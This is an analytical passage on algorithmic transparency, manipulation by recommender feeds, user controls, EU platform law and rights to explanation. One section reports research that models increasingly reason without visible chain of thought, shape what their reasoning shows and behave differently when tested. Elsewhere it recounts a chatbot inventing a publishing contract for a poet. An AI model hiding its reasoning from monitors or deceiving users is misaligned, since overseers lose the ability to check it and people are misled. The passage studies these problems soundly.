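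Other limits would remain even if the organisation were completely honest. When Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas, its engineers had full access to the system but could not say precisely where the problem arose, according to Ananny and Crawford. A system that keeps learning also changes after any inspection, so the findings may soon be out of date. Ananny and Crawford recommend looking across a system rather than inside it, at how people, institutions, code and data work together. On this view, an investigator should examine not only a lender's formula but also the staff who apply it and the firms that supply the records.

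One reply is that few people ever thought seeing inside a system was enough. Ananny and Crawford themselves accept that access to code may be necessary, and Bekavac and Mayer argue for it. Outside tests can show how a system behaves but not why, and auditors have mostly had to rely on such tests. Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 algorithm-auditing studies, only one of which inspected source code directly. Inspection can also turn up a specific, objectionable rule, as it did with the 2023 multipliers for the checkmark.

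*Transparent to whom?* (2018) argues that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience for what its owner discloses. That audience could be a group of researchers or a consumer organisation, so the burden need not fall on individuals, but without power it can be right and still be ignored. In Finland, disclosure led to a change because a tribunal received the information and could act against the company. Ananny and Crawford's argument is therefore a strong objection to publishing code as a substitute for regulation, but a much weaker objection to giving code to a regulator.

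### Whether showing people the workings helps

Someone who has both the information and the power to act on it may still not use it well. An early set of experiments, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), tested this with 3,800 participants. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple model, which multiplied facts about an apartment by fixed amounts and added up the results. Some saw a "clear" model that displayed those amounts, while others saw a "black box" that gave only the prediction. The model used either two facts (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference between the groups had to come from how the model was presented.

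In the first experiment, 1,250 participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those with the clear two-fact model were best at guessing its predictions, but they followed it no more closely than people with the eight-fact black box followed theirs. Following the model would have helped them, because on ordinary apartments it was more accurate, on average, than the participants were.

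The last two apartments tested whether participants would follow bad predictions. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its predictions were far too high for a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms and an invented one with three. For the three-bathroom apartment, participants who could see the $350,000 figure stayed closer to the model's prediction than those who could not. They also made larger errors when estimating the price of the two-bathroom apartment, and participants who had no model estimated that price most accurately.

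A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average, gave much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those with a clear model then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. The fourth added a note that certain apartments were unusual, and the clear model's disadvantage almost disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the displayed figures had overloaded people, so they didn't notice how odd the apartments were.

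The clear model thus helped people predict the system's output without giving them better control over the result. A short warning about an unusual case helped more than the complete formula. The participants were members of the public earning a few dollars for an online task, and a loan officer with years of practice might do better. The participants also could not change the model. An auditor with weeks to study the same formula could notice the bathroom figure and tell the designer to fix it, so the experiments are better evidence about people who use a model's advice than about those who govern the model. Still, this formula had at most eight terms, while large language models have billions of adjustable numbers, and displaying them would not help anyone make a decision.

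### How far developers understand their own models

The companies that build the most advanced AI models have the code, choose the training goals and can examine the data, but they still cannot generally explain why a model produced a particular answer. They can collect partial evidence. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a May 2026 summary of a report by the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists four sources: the model's internal activity, the text in which it reasons before answering, its actions, and its messages to other AI systems. The institute interviewed 25 experts and concluded that current methods largely work for today's models but depend on features that may not last.

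An AI model's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought, is among the most useful sources for understanding the model. It is in ordinary language, so a person or another AI model can read it and look for signs of trouble. But it is only evidence about the underlying computation, and a model can sometimes solve a problem without writing down the steps. Experts disagree about whether future models will reason entirely in internal states that people can't read.

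By December the institute was reporting that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. In the pre-release tests described in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), new models increasingly solved hard problems without visible reasoning, and they had become better at controlling what their reasoning showed when asked to. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind that article, that some of the changes came faster than they had expected.

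The developer OpenAI similarly expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models better at predicting text can also do more reasoning without writing it down, and that some later stages of training can increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect.

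Developers can still judge a model by how it behaves, as a driver judges a car, but this method is becoming less reliable because advanced models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour. A driver would have the same problem with brakes that worked better during inspections than on the road. Developers often use a second AI model to monitor the first, which helps them check more material but leaves them relying on another system they only partly understand. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

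Developers still have some control over a model even without knowing how it computes its answers. They can restrict what it has access to, withdraw it, or decide not to release it. But they lack a reliable way to tell in advance when they will need to take these steps.

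## When a choice steered by a system is still a person's own

A developer who fully understood a system could still use it to steer other people. They would choose what to watch or buy, but the developer would have arranged the choice, and it isn't obvious when such a choice is still their own. That depends partly on the method of influence and partly on what makes a desire someone's own.

### Four ways to sell a coffee machine

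Suppose the company behind a shopping app wants Lena to replace her coffee machine with an expensive new one. It could persuade her by giving her reasons she can weigh, such as the new machine using half as much electricity. A discount also counts as persuasion, because it openly gives her another reason to buy and she loses nothing by refusing.

The company could instead nudge Lena by putting the expensive machine at the top of the page. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who popularised the term, define a nudge as any feature of the setting in which people choose that predictably changes what they do, without ruling out an option or significantly changing their economic incentives. The machine's position on the page gives her no reason to buy it, and she can scroll past it.

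Manipulation bypasses or exploits Lena's reasoning. For example, the company might work out from her past purchases that she spends most freely when she is anxious late at night, and show her the machine only then, with a note saying only two are left. She would think she had come across it by chance.

Coercion leaves her only one acceptable option. The company could threaten to delete ten years of family photographs from her account unless she bought the machine. This may well be worse for her than manipulation, but she would know what was happening and could tell a friend why she had bought it. If she had bought it because of the late-night advertisement, her explanation would leave out the main cause.

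### Hidden influence

The line between nudging and manipulation is the hardest to draw. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as intentionally hidden influence on another person's decision-making. It usually works by exploiting a vulnerability, such as anxiety or the habit of overrating whatever comes easily to mind. They worry more about influence that targets one person's particular weaknesses, though manipulation doesn't require such targeting. A nutrition label is a nudge but not manipulation, because shoppers know why it is there.

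It follows that people can manipulate someone for her own good. The paper gives the example of a martini lover who agrees that she shouldn't drink that evening. Her friends secretly plan to post articles about the calories in alcohol where she will see them, and she stays sober. The articles may be accurate and the decision a good one, but she thought the decision was her own when her friends had planned it. Susser and colleagues would say she was manipulated even if she would have stayed sober anyway, because they think the harm lies in the interference with how she decided.

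Sunstein objects that nobody can specify what an influencer would have to reveal. Governments put disturbing pictures on cigarette packets without explaining the psychology of disgust. Susser and colleagues answer that people manage with roughly correct assumptions, and smokers can guess that health officials want to discourage them from smoking. If the alcohol lobby had secretly paid officials to move people from smoking to drinking, the same pictures would be a hidden influence. On this view, Lena can avoid manipulation without knowing the app's ranking formula, but she needs a roughly correct idea of what the formula is for.

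The legal scholar Karen Yeung is more concerned with influence that keeps changing. Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, contrasts a speed hump with Google Maps. The hump slows every vehicle, including ambulances. If a driver ignores a turn suggested by Google Maps, it calculates a new route from her new position and the current traffic. Yeung uses "hypernudge" for nudging that continually adjusts to the individual in this way. The software changes what it shows a person in response to her behaviour and to trends across the population, and it also returns data that the company can store and reuse. Facebook can affect millions of people with a single change, whereas a speed hump affects one or two vehicles at a time.

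Google Maps continuously adjusts its directions as a person drives, and most drivers are glad of the help. The driver chose the destination and can tell whether she has reached it. A feed adjusts in much the same way, but the company chooses the goal, which might be more time spent watching, and the viewer may never learn what it is. Continuous adjustment makes any influence stronger, but it threatens a person's control mainly when it serves a goal that she neither set nor knows about.

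### Manipulation in plain sight

Some philosophers deny that manipulation has to be hidden. Susser and colleagues discuss several counterexamples, including Anne Barnhill's case of the blatant guilt trip. In another, from Moti Gorin, an employee openly tries to get a co-worker, a recovering alcoholic, to relapse so that he can beat her to a promotion. A software example is Uber's app, which might tell drivers who tried to log off that they were only $10 away from earning $330. The message exploited people's preoccupation with reaching goals, and a driver who had read about this trick might still accept one more ride.

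The reply is that someone who knows about an influence can weigh it like any other fact. On this view, the influence is coercion if he can't resist it, and if he can resist but gives in, a bad reason has persuaded him. This is unconvincing in the Uber driver's case. Uber did not coerce him, since logging off was still an acceptable option. It hardly gave him a reason to keep driving either, because nothing important happens at $330. The message exploited a weakness he knew he had. So concealment is probably a very effective means of manipulation, but not a necessary one.

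Klenk, in *Rethinking Manipulation*, instead proposes indifference as the criterion. On this view, a manipulator does not choose a method of influence in order to reveal reasons to the other person. The Uber message fits, and so does a feed that selects whatever keeps people watching, even if the company admits doing so. The criterion could also cover Rushkoff's feed that shows people their former partners having fun, which Susser and colleagues would have to exclude if nobody meant to hide anything. *The Dark Side of Digital Influence* warns that well-meaning people who use AI to influence others may become manipulative without intending to.

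Indifference to whether an influence reveals reasons to people may be too broad a test for manipulation. A restaurant owner who plays slow music so that diners stay for dessert is not trying to reveal reasons to them, but few people would call the music manipulation.

### Two tests of whether a desire is one's own

Philosophers have also asked what makes a desire a person's own, whatever method produced it. Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires about those desires, such as wanting not to want the cigarette. On his account, people act as themselves when they act on desires they endorse on reflection. By this standard, an addict who wishes he were free of his addiction is not acting as himself when he gives in to it.

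*Recommended Selves* applies the test to feeds. Suppose someone skips one video and watches the next for twelve seconds. She may want more videos like the second. She may have found it eye-catching but have no preference, or think it a waste of time and want the kind she skipped, or want something different from both. She may have hated it, or she may not have been watching because her husband started talking to her. A recommender that relies only on watch time cannot distinguish these cases and will probably show her more videos like the second. The essay concludes that such systems frustrate second-order desires by design, and suggests that platforms ask people what they want to see.

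A weakness of reflective endorsement is that other people can shape it too. A platform could fill Lena's feed with videos praising late-night shopping as self-care until she both shopped at night and approved of doing so. She would then pass Frankfurt's test because the platform had manipulated her approval as well as her behavior.

Under a historical test, whether a desire is a person's own depends on how it arose. The test can't require a desire free of outside influence, because people get their tastes from parents, friends and the place they grew up. In a more plausible version, the desire is her own if she would still accept it after learning how she came to have it. Susser and colleagues suggest something close to this when they write that people would feel estranged from their choices if they knew that someone was secretly driving them toward a certain result.

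Suppose Daniel had no interest in pottery until a feed showed him a video about it. Two years later he owns a wheel, spends his Saturdays at it and is glad that he does. By Frankfurt's test the taste is his, even though a recommender created it. By the historical test, it depends on how the recommender created it. If it showed him pottery because other people who watched woodworking videos had liked it, he probably wouldn't mind, just as he wouldn't mind if a friend had introduced him to it. He might object if he learned that a kiln manufacturer had paid the platform to find lonely men and show them pottery whenever they seemed low.

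Daniel could be angry about that and still keep the wheel. The manufacturer wronged him, and he did not control how the taste began. But he has since tested it for two years, mostly away from the feed, with plenty of chances to get bored. A bad history gives people a reason to distrust a desire, and later experience can remove that reason. This is harder for a taste that someone can satisfy only in the feed, such as a taste for watching other people make pots, because the recommender that created the taste also supplies most of the experience by which they might judge it.

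### Farah's mistake

People also use feeds to find out what they want. *Recommended Selves* describes how the BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters. The philosopher Casey Doyle has warned that people who defer to an algorithm about what is in their own minds stop making up their minds for themselves. *Recommended Selves* replies that the recommendations led House to ask a question, which she answered herself rather than deferring to them.

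In the essay's less happy invented example, Farah comes from a conservative Muslim family and now thinks of herself as progressive. Her feed shows her a lot of content aimed at conservative Muslim women, and she concludes that she must be behaving like one. Annoyed, she spends more time with progressive friends and limits contact with her relatives. But the feed may have shown her this content because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents, and not because of anything she did.

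Farah passes Frankfurt's test, since she wants to be progressive and acts accordingly, and nobody has manipulated her. But she has made a decision about her family based on a false belief about why she saw some videos. People can therefore pass both tests and still lose control, by misreading an influence and acting on the misreading. A short explanation would be enough to correct Farah's belief, provided it told her the right thing. *Recommended Selves* notes that "users like you" is useless unless the person learns whether "like you" refers to behaviour or location.

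### Wrong answers about voting

The difference between error and manipulation became important in practice before the American midterm elections of November 2026. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for the broadcaster NPR that millions of Americans were asking AI about the elections and that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

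A nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned a study of seven chatbots and AI search tools using questions that people commonly type into Google. Gardner's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reports that, in an October sample, 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote contained a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9 per cent could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. On these questions, one in three answers from Anthropic's Claude was wrong or outdated, compared with one in ten from OpenAI's ChatGPT. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that Claude gave registration deadlines for one Michigan district that were later than the real ones, and that both companies disputed parts of the findings. A separate test,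 ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), found that 12 per cent of answers to general questions in English could meaningfully mislead voters, and that one model twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

A voter who misses a deadline because an automated system gave her the wrong date has lost control over whether she votes. But her aim was still her own, and nobody was trying to stop her. The error is a failure of quality, which the company running the system can fix by correcting the date or sending people to the election office. It would become manipulation if the company knew that the wrong dates mostly reached one party's supporters and left them in place for that reason. The voter would lose the same thing in both cases, so the difference is the company's conduct.

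A system can manipulate people even if everything it tells them is accurate. A company could instruct a chatbot to mention only facts that favoured one candidate, and a test for errors would not detect this. Yeung discusses a similar worry that a social media platform could use its data to manipulate how people vote, which the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain named "digital gerrymandering".

A chatbot can recommend a candidate without making an error or manipulating the voter. In NPR's test, four of five chatbots produced lists of candidates to vote for when pushed. A voter who asks for such a list knows she is getting advice and can ignore it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) interviewed a man who had used a chatbot this way after years of working out from the newspaper which candidates matched his values. He felt "a bit lazy" and was not sure everything it told him was correct. He had noticed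 the influence and had doubts about it, which Lena could not do with her coffee machine. But he could not easily have told whether the chatbot had left something out.

### Many options and little choice

These examples concern single decisions. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) considers larger ones, such as choosing a career, and borrows three terms from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. Opting means facing a life-changing decision that is hard to reverse, while aware of the life one is giving up. In Ji's reading, converting means being forced into a new outlook before one can make it one's own. Drifting means entering a new life by small steps without noticing the commitment. The terms describe how someone enters a future, not how well it turns out.

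Ji argues that AI systems can make drifting or converting look like opting. A student might ask a careers tool for advice and get 50 occupations, ranked by how well they fit her and how likely she is to find work. She has more options than students had a generation ago, but her agency can still be weaker. The ranking depends on the tool's definition of a good fit, and its percentages make the future look predictable. She can't learn from them what it will be like to become a person who has spent 20 years in one of these jobs. She may pick the first job on the list and feel that she has chosen her life, without ever asking whether she wanted the kind of life that the list was ranking.

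Ji's most dramatic case is that of a security guard in Guangdong, China, who wrote poems in his spare time. Over several months, a chatbot praised his work, then invented a publishing contract with a 100,000-yuan advance and sent him to a real address to sign it, but nobody came. He printed more than 500 pages of the chats and took a train to the company's office to demand an explanation. The case shows how strongly a chatbot can affect someone's hopes, but it fits the argument poorly because the main problem was that the contract did not exist. The student is a better example because everything the tool tells her could be true.

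Ji accepts that nobody chooses a career free of such influence, since parents, teachers and the local job market also affect which futures seem realistic, often leaving far fewer options. Ji also accepts that many people drift into work they come to love, but argues that AI differs because it speeds up a slow process. People normally form an ambition through trial, disappointment and conversation, and a system can give them a finished plan before any of that has happened.

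This is an empirical claim, and Ji supports it with philosophical argument and cases rather than a comparison of people who planned their lives with and without AI. It could easily be true of only some people. A student in a small town whose teachers know only five occupations may learn from a chatbot that she could become a hydrologist, and then spend years finding out whether she wants to. Ji's worry about people with few other advisers and little money to recover from a mistake is more convincing, because one recommendation can matter much more to them. Ji's proposed remedies include having systems state which questions they cannot answer and keep alternatives in view until the person makes a commitment that is hard to undo.

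### Whether learning of an influence restores control

If the trouble with manipulation is that people don't know about it, telling them should help. Yeung imagines a cafeteria manager who puts up a sign at the entrance explaining that the healthier food is in the most prominent places because customers are more likely to choose it there. The sign might remove the objection to the nudge, particularly if customers can eat elsewhere, but it would probably also make the nudge less effective.

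Online notices rarely work like that sign. Yeung cites an estimate that reading every privacy policy a person accepts would take 244 hours a year. A notice detailed enough to be informative is too long to read, and a short one leaves out what matters. Yeung considers what Facebook would have to write if it used its feed to favour certain politicians. Saying that it designs the feed for commercial success would not be enough. Telling users that the feed encourages them to support Facebook's preferred candidates would be clear, and those who stayed might count as having consented. But most users would never read the notice, and some would feel unable to leave.

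It also matters when a person learns the truth. A voter who finds out the real registration deadline a week after it has passed still can't vote. A hypernudge can also change after someone has noticed it. If Lena stops buying things at midnight, the app may record that too and target her on Sunday afternoons instead.

When an influence depends on a false belief, correcting the belief in time can be enough. Farah could call her relatives as soon as she learned that her feed reflected her postcode. But an influence that works through craving, habit or loneliness can continue after the person discovers it, as the Uber driver found. Knowing about the trick gives him a reason to act against it, for instance by deciding before a shift when he will stop. Carrying out that decision takes some self-control, or an app that lets him turn the messages off.

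## Whether awareness and settings give people control over their feeds

Most feeds have settings for turning things off, and many people know that software picks what they see. Platforms and lawmakers rely heavily on awareness and settings as remedies. Whether either gives people control depends partly on how the software infers what they want.

### How a feed infers what someone wants

The software has little information about a new account, so it usually starts with videos that are popular with other people. It then records each response as a viewer, a video and an outcome, such as a like or a skip. A model trained on huge numbers of these records represents viewers who behave alike with similar sets of numbers, and it does the same for videos that attract the same viewers. If the new viewer finishes three videos about sourdough, the model raises its estimate of how likely she is to finish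 other videos that sourdough watchers finished. She then sees more baking videos, and her reactions to them become new records. Since she can react only to what she sees, the software collects plenty of evidence about her interest in baking and little about subjects it rarely shows her.

A feed can adapt quickly to what an account watches. In the TikTok audit by Kaplan and colleagues, automated accounts searched for a topic, watched 25 of the results and then went through 200 videos in the feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest within about two seconds. When the topic was cooking, it made up 44.5 per cent of the 200 videos, compared with 8.5 per cent for an account that skipped everything. For sports betting, the figures were 44.5 and 1.5 per cent.

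Such a feed can put a video first even if the viewer doesn't much like it. Suppose the feed gives one point for a finished video and five for a like, and multiplies each by its estimated probability. A car crash video that she has a 70 per cent chance of finishing and a 1 per cent chance of liking scores 0.75. A pottery lesson with a 30 per cent chance of a finish and a 5 per cent chance of a like scores 0.55, so the crash comes first. If the company made a like worth 15 points, the lesson would come first, with 1.05 to the crash's 0.85, even though nothing about the viewer had changed.

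Economists call the preferences they infer from behaviour "revealed" and the ones people report "stated". Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, argue that feeds pick up immediate impulses, and that fast, engaging videos leave people few moments to notice that they would rather be watching something else. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) thought feeds ran mainly on engagement, and they too questioned whether this captured what they really wanted. One called a feed built to maximise engagement a "war zone".

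Stated preferences have faults too. Someone may ask for documentaries because she wants to be a person who watches them, and then enjoy comedy clips more. But to set a goal for her feed, she has to be able to state it, and watching or skipping videos is a poor way to state a goal.

### What users know

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, and found that 62.5 per cent didn't know their feed was filtered. These users thought they missed friends' posts because they scrolled too fast or visited too rarely. The participant quoted in the title never saw a certain friend's posts and had taken this as a sign that they weren't close.

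The researchers then showed participants what Facebook had left out. Many were angry at first, but more than half came to appreciate the filtering, because a lot of the hidden material didn't interest them. Two to six months later, 30 of the 40 answered a follow-up. Of these, 21 said they had started trying to influence their feeds, mostly by changing settings or being more careful about what they liked. One had stopped using Facebook because she felt lied to. The study had no comparison group and relied on participants' own accounts, so it is only suggestive about the effects of awareness.

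People seem to know more now. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) surveyed 100 users. Most had deliberately interacted with or avoided content to change their own recommendations, and 32 had done so to change what other people saw. One ignored a post in the hope that the platform would show it to fewer people. The newer figures may partly reflect who answered, since Eslami and colleagues' earlier sample roughly matched the American population in age, gender, race and income.

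People who know in general that an algorithm selects their feed often don't know the details that would help them control it. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) found that users favour posts near the top of a feed without recognising that position influences them. It also cites a survey in which 44 per cent of YouTube users did not know that the "Not interested" button was meant to affect recommendations.

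Users fill such gaps with theories about how their feeds work. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes research on TikTok users who follow accounts and share videos to make the feed fit their identity, or to help marginalised people's videos get seen. Other theories are wrong or impossible to check. Eslami and colleagues mention teenagers who added product names to their Facebook posts because they believed posts with commercial words ranked higher.

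*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) concludes that people can predict a complex feed algorithm if it is compact and meets certain other conditions. Facebook's feed algorithm already used close to 100,000 factors in 2015.

People who try to steer a feed through their own behaviour may gain some influence over it, but they can also lose some freedom in using it. *Pilot* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2026) cites research on people who avoid posts they would otherwise engage with, for fear of changing later recommendations. Someone curious about a video of a car crash, for instance, might skip it because of how it could affect tomorrow's feed.

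### What "Not interested" does on TikTok

A button for adjusting the feed should make this guesswork unnecessary. To test TikTok's button, Kaplan and colleagues recorded the viewing history of an account that had shown interest in one topic, then replayed it to TikTok from new accounts. Because these copies had the same viewing history, the researchers could attribute later differences between their feeds to how they had treated each copy.

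In a preliminary trial, cooking made up 30.5 per cent of the next 200 videos shown to account copies that kept watching cooking videos. The share was 16 per cent for copies that skipped cooking videos and 4.75 per cent for copies that marked each one "Not interested", which was not statistically different from the share for an account with no personalisation. The main experiment had 15 runs, five each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. Marking videos "Not interested" reduced videos on the topic more than skipping did in ten runs, and about as much in the other five.

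After each account had rejected a topic for 200 videos, some of the copies started watching it again while others kept rejecting it. Kaplan and colleagues counted a "relapse" when the accounts that resumed watching received significantly more of the topic than those that didn't. This happened in 11 of 15 runs where the accounts had rejected the topic by skipping videos, and in 5 of 15 where they had used "Not interested".

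A relapse may sometimes be welcome, since someone who starts watching cooking videos again may want them back. It is more troubling for a person trying to give up gambling, who might ask for no betting videos on Monday and then watch several on a bad Friday night. Relapses were rarer for sports betting, but one of the five accounts that had used the button had one. If the feed gives Friday's behaviour more weight than Monday's request, the person loses the control that the button seemed to offer.

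The automated accounts were also more persistent than most people would be. They rejected every video they recognised as on the topic, and showed no other interests. Many real users report that the button doesn't work. Kaplan and colleagues think these reports are compatible with a measurable reduction, because the reduction may be smaller than users expect. The results may not apply to other platforms. Barua and colleagues cite research suggesting that negative feedback has little effect on YouTube.

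### Feeds that people describe for themselves

When someone rejects a post, the software has to infer why. Goyal and colleagues tested PILOT, a tool for building feeds on the social network Bluesky, with ten participants. One pressed "rarely show" on posts in a language they couldn't read, and the system inferred that they disliked art and design. For seven of the ten, the system inferred the wrong reason for at least one reaction.

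Each participant tried three versions of PILOT. The simplest had buttons on each post and a choice of sources. The next added filters for keywords and authors, a visible list of stored preferences, and a box for requests in plain language. The most complete version added topic matching by meaning, adjustable weights, explanations, and a history that users could roll back.

More controls didn't always feel like more work. Four participants found a simpler version more demanding, largely because mistakes were harder to fix. Eight trusted the simplest version to interpret them correctly, and nine trusted the fullest. Six trusted the middle version, which showed people their rules but not what the rules had done. But the number who said the controls interfered with reading rose from one with the simplest version to three with the middle one and five with the fullest.

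Six participants wanted more variety or balance, but no version let them ask for it directly. One liked having "maybe 10% of the algorithm not really listening to me". The sample was small and mostly people in science and technology, so the study is better evidence of what kinds of problems people meet than of how common those problems are.

Describing a feed in plain language lets people give reasons, but they often leave out something important. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people to describe a feed they would like. Half then answered an AI interviewer's questions about the feed's purpose, its topics and the qualities they wanted in posts. The rest wrote a second description with written guidance on the same points. Software used each description to build a feed of real Bluesky posts, and participants compared their two feeds without being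 told which was which.

The interview helped moderately. Of those who had one, 48 per cent preferred the resulting feed, 29 per cent preferred the feed from their first description, and 23 per cent had no preference. Written guidance made no clear difference. The interviewer's questions were often simple. When one participant had asked for news of "my community", the interviewer established that this meant northeast Ohio. Some people found the more detailed feeds extremely repetitive. The experiment compared two feeds that people had described, so it doesn't show that either was better than an ordinary feed based on engagement.

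Compass, a browser extension built by Barua and colleagues, lets people keep their ordinary YouTube Shorts feed and steer it. Users write down what they want more or less of, and Compass occasionally asks them about a video as they scroll. When the feed contains too little of what they asked for, Compass searches for suitable videos, then plays and likes them in a background tab so that YouTube recommends more like them. It can also insert or remove videos itself.

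In a ten-day trial, eight people used Compass and seven used a version in which they had to open a separate page to change their preferences or readjust the feed. Videos matching what people had asked to see made up 49.3 per cent of the Compass feeds and 20.3 per cent of the others. Compass users refined their preferences 11.5 times each on average, while the other seven people made one refinement in total, and one of them forgot the system existed.

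The difference for unwanted videos was not significant, and the paper calls its results suggestive because the groups were so small. Still, the trial makes it plausible that settings pages achieve little because people have to remember them when the feed is most distracting. Compass users gained influence over one automated system by relying on another, which did much of the steering for them and which YouTube could presumably block.

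### Feeling in control and being in control

People who say they feel in control of a feed may be mistaken. *The Illusion of Control* (Vaccaro et al., 2018) found that people were more satisfied with a feed when it had control settings, whether or not the settings worked, an effect that resembled a placebo. When a setting didn't do what participants expected, they often held themselves responsible.

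A larger experiment found a much weaker effect. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, had 762 people browse a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, and others had an identical slider that showed random posts. The original study had found that a fake slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale, but in this one the largest difference between any two groups was equivalent to about 0.13 points. Using the fake slider raised the estimated probability of feeling in control from 8 to 12 per cent, and only about 30 per cent of people given a slider used it.

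Research outside social media also suggests that people are harder to fool than the first study implied. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, in which having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get a good outcome unless it actually improved their chances.

Even a small placebo effect is a reason not to judge a setting only by how users feel about it. In *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed 19 people a mock-up of TikTok with sliders for how much each kind of personal data should count. The interviews indicate people want finer controls than the on/off switches they usually get. But a mock-up cannot show whether moving a slider would change a real feed as intended.

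TikTok users who think the "Not interested" button does nothing may, by contrast, have more influence than they realise, but they are unlikely to use it if they have given up on the button. A fair test of a setting would ask people what they want, let them use the setting under ordinary conditions, and check what the feed then shows them. The Compass trial came closest to this because it measured both the videos and the users' sense of control, and both improved.

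### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act contains two rules on recommender systems. Article 27 requires online platforms, except those run by small firms, to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. The explanation must include the most significant criteria, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options users have for changing the parameters. If a platform offers several options, it must let users switch between them at any time, in the same part of the screen where the ranked material appears.

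Article 38 applies to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which generally means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each of their recommender systems must have at least one option that isn't based on profiling. Profiling here means the automated use of personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their interests or behaviour.

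The largest platforms introduced such options in 2023. TikTok let European users turn off personalisation and see videos popular in their area and around the world. Meta offered versions of Reels and Stories on Facebook and Instagram that show only accounts the user follows, newest first. But Meta's apps returned users to the profiled feed when they reopened the app. In October 2025, in a case brought by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to make the alternative easy to reach and to preserve the user's choice.

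These rules let people opt out of profiling but give them little control over what their feeds show. Article 27 doesn't require a platform to create any options, and Article 38 requires only one, which doesn't have to be good. A TikTok user who turns off personalisation because of betting videos also loses the pottery videos she likes, and gets whatever is popular instead. She may well be better off with her old feed, even if she dislikes parts of it.

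The Act also doesn't require platforms to publish how many people choose the unprofiled option, so outsiders have little basis for judging how much it is used. The experiments suggest that few people would use any setting they had to look for, since only about three in ten used a slider that was already on their screen. Barua and colleagues note that feeds based on engagement keep users longer than chronological ones, so platforms have little commercial reason to promote the option.

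### Letting someone else do the ranking

Compass works without YouTube's cooperation. In 2020, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford University proposed an approach known as middleware, which would depend on platforms letting outside services rank or filter posts for users. The platform would still host the posts, but a user could choose a ranking by a newspaper, a consumer organisation or a group of birdwatchers.

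Supporters of middleware want to reduce the power of a few companies to decide what billions of people see. Middleware would also reduce how much each user has to understand. She wouldn't need to know how a ranking works if she had good reason to trust whoever ran it and could easily leave. Competition might then push the services to rank in ways users approve of on reflection.

Bluesky comes close to this already, because anyone can build a feed there and offer it to others. Popowski and colleagues report that people can choose among tens of thousands of custom feeds, some of which have tens of thousands of users. Barua and colleagues report that only a small fraction of users on platforms with custom feeds ever build one. That matters less because most people would only have to pick a feed. But they would still have to compare services whose quality is hard to judge in advance, and many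 would probably keep the platform's default.

Privacy is a harder problem. A service that ranks posts from a user's friends needs to read them, including posts they meant only for her. She can agree to share her own data but can't consent for her friends. Bluesky largely avoids this problem because its posts are public. On other networks, the service could run on the user's own device and send nothing back. It could also rank only public posts, but then it would be of little use for keeping up with friends.

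Critics also fear that people will choose feeds that only confirm what they believe. Feeds based on engagement aren't neutral either, since they can also narrow what people see, usually without users choosing this. The experiments had mixed results. Some of the feeds in Popowski and colleagues' study were too repetitive even for the people who had described them, but the Compass feeds were about as diverse as the others in that trial, and several PILOT users wanted to see things they hadn't asked for. None of these studies tested whether people would choose political news they disagree with. If most people would not, each could control their own feed while public debate suffered, and individual settings cannot solve that problem.

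## Explanation and appeal for people subject to automated decisions

People who dislike their social media feed can look for a setting to change, but people refused a loan or told to repay benefits usually have nothing to adjust. They can ask why it happened and appeal. How much control this gives them depends on what the institution has to tell them and who hears the appeal.

### Why institutions might owe people an explanation

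In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced IMPACT, a statistical model for rating schoolteachers, to help it decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to tell them why. Sarah Bax, who taught maths, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh takes up her question in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) and argues for a right in four steps:

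1. People have a strong interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to influence the rules they live under, plan around those rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness.
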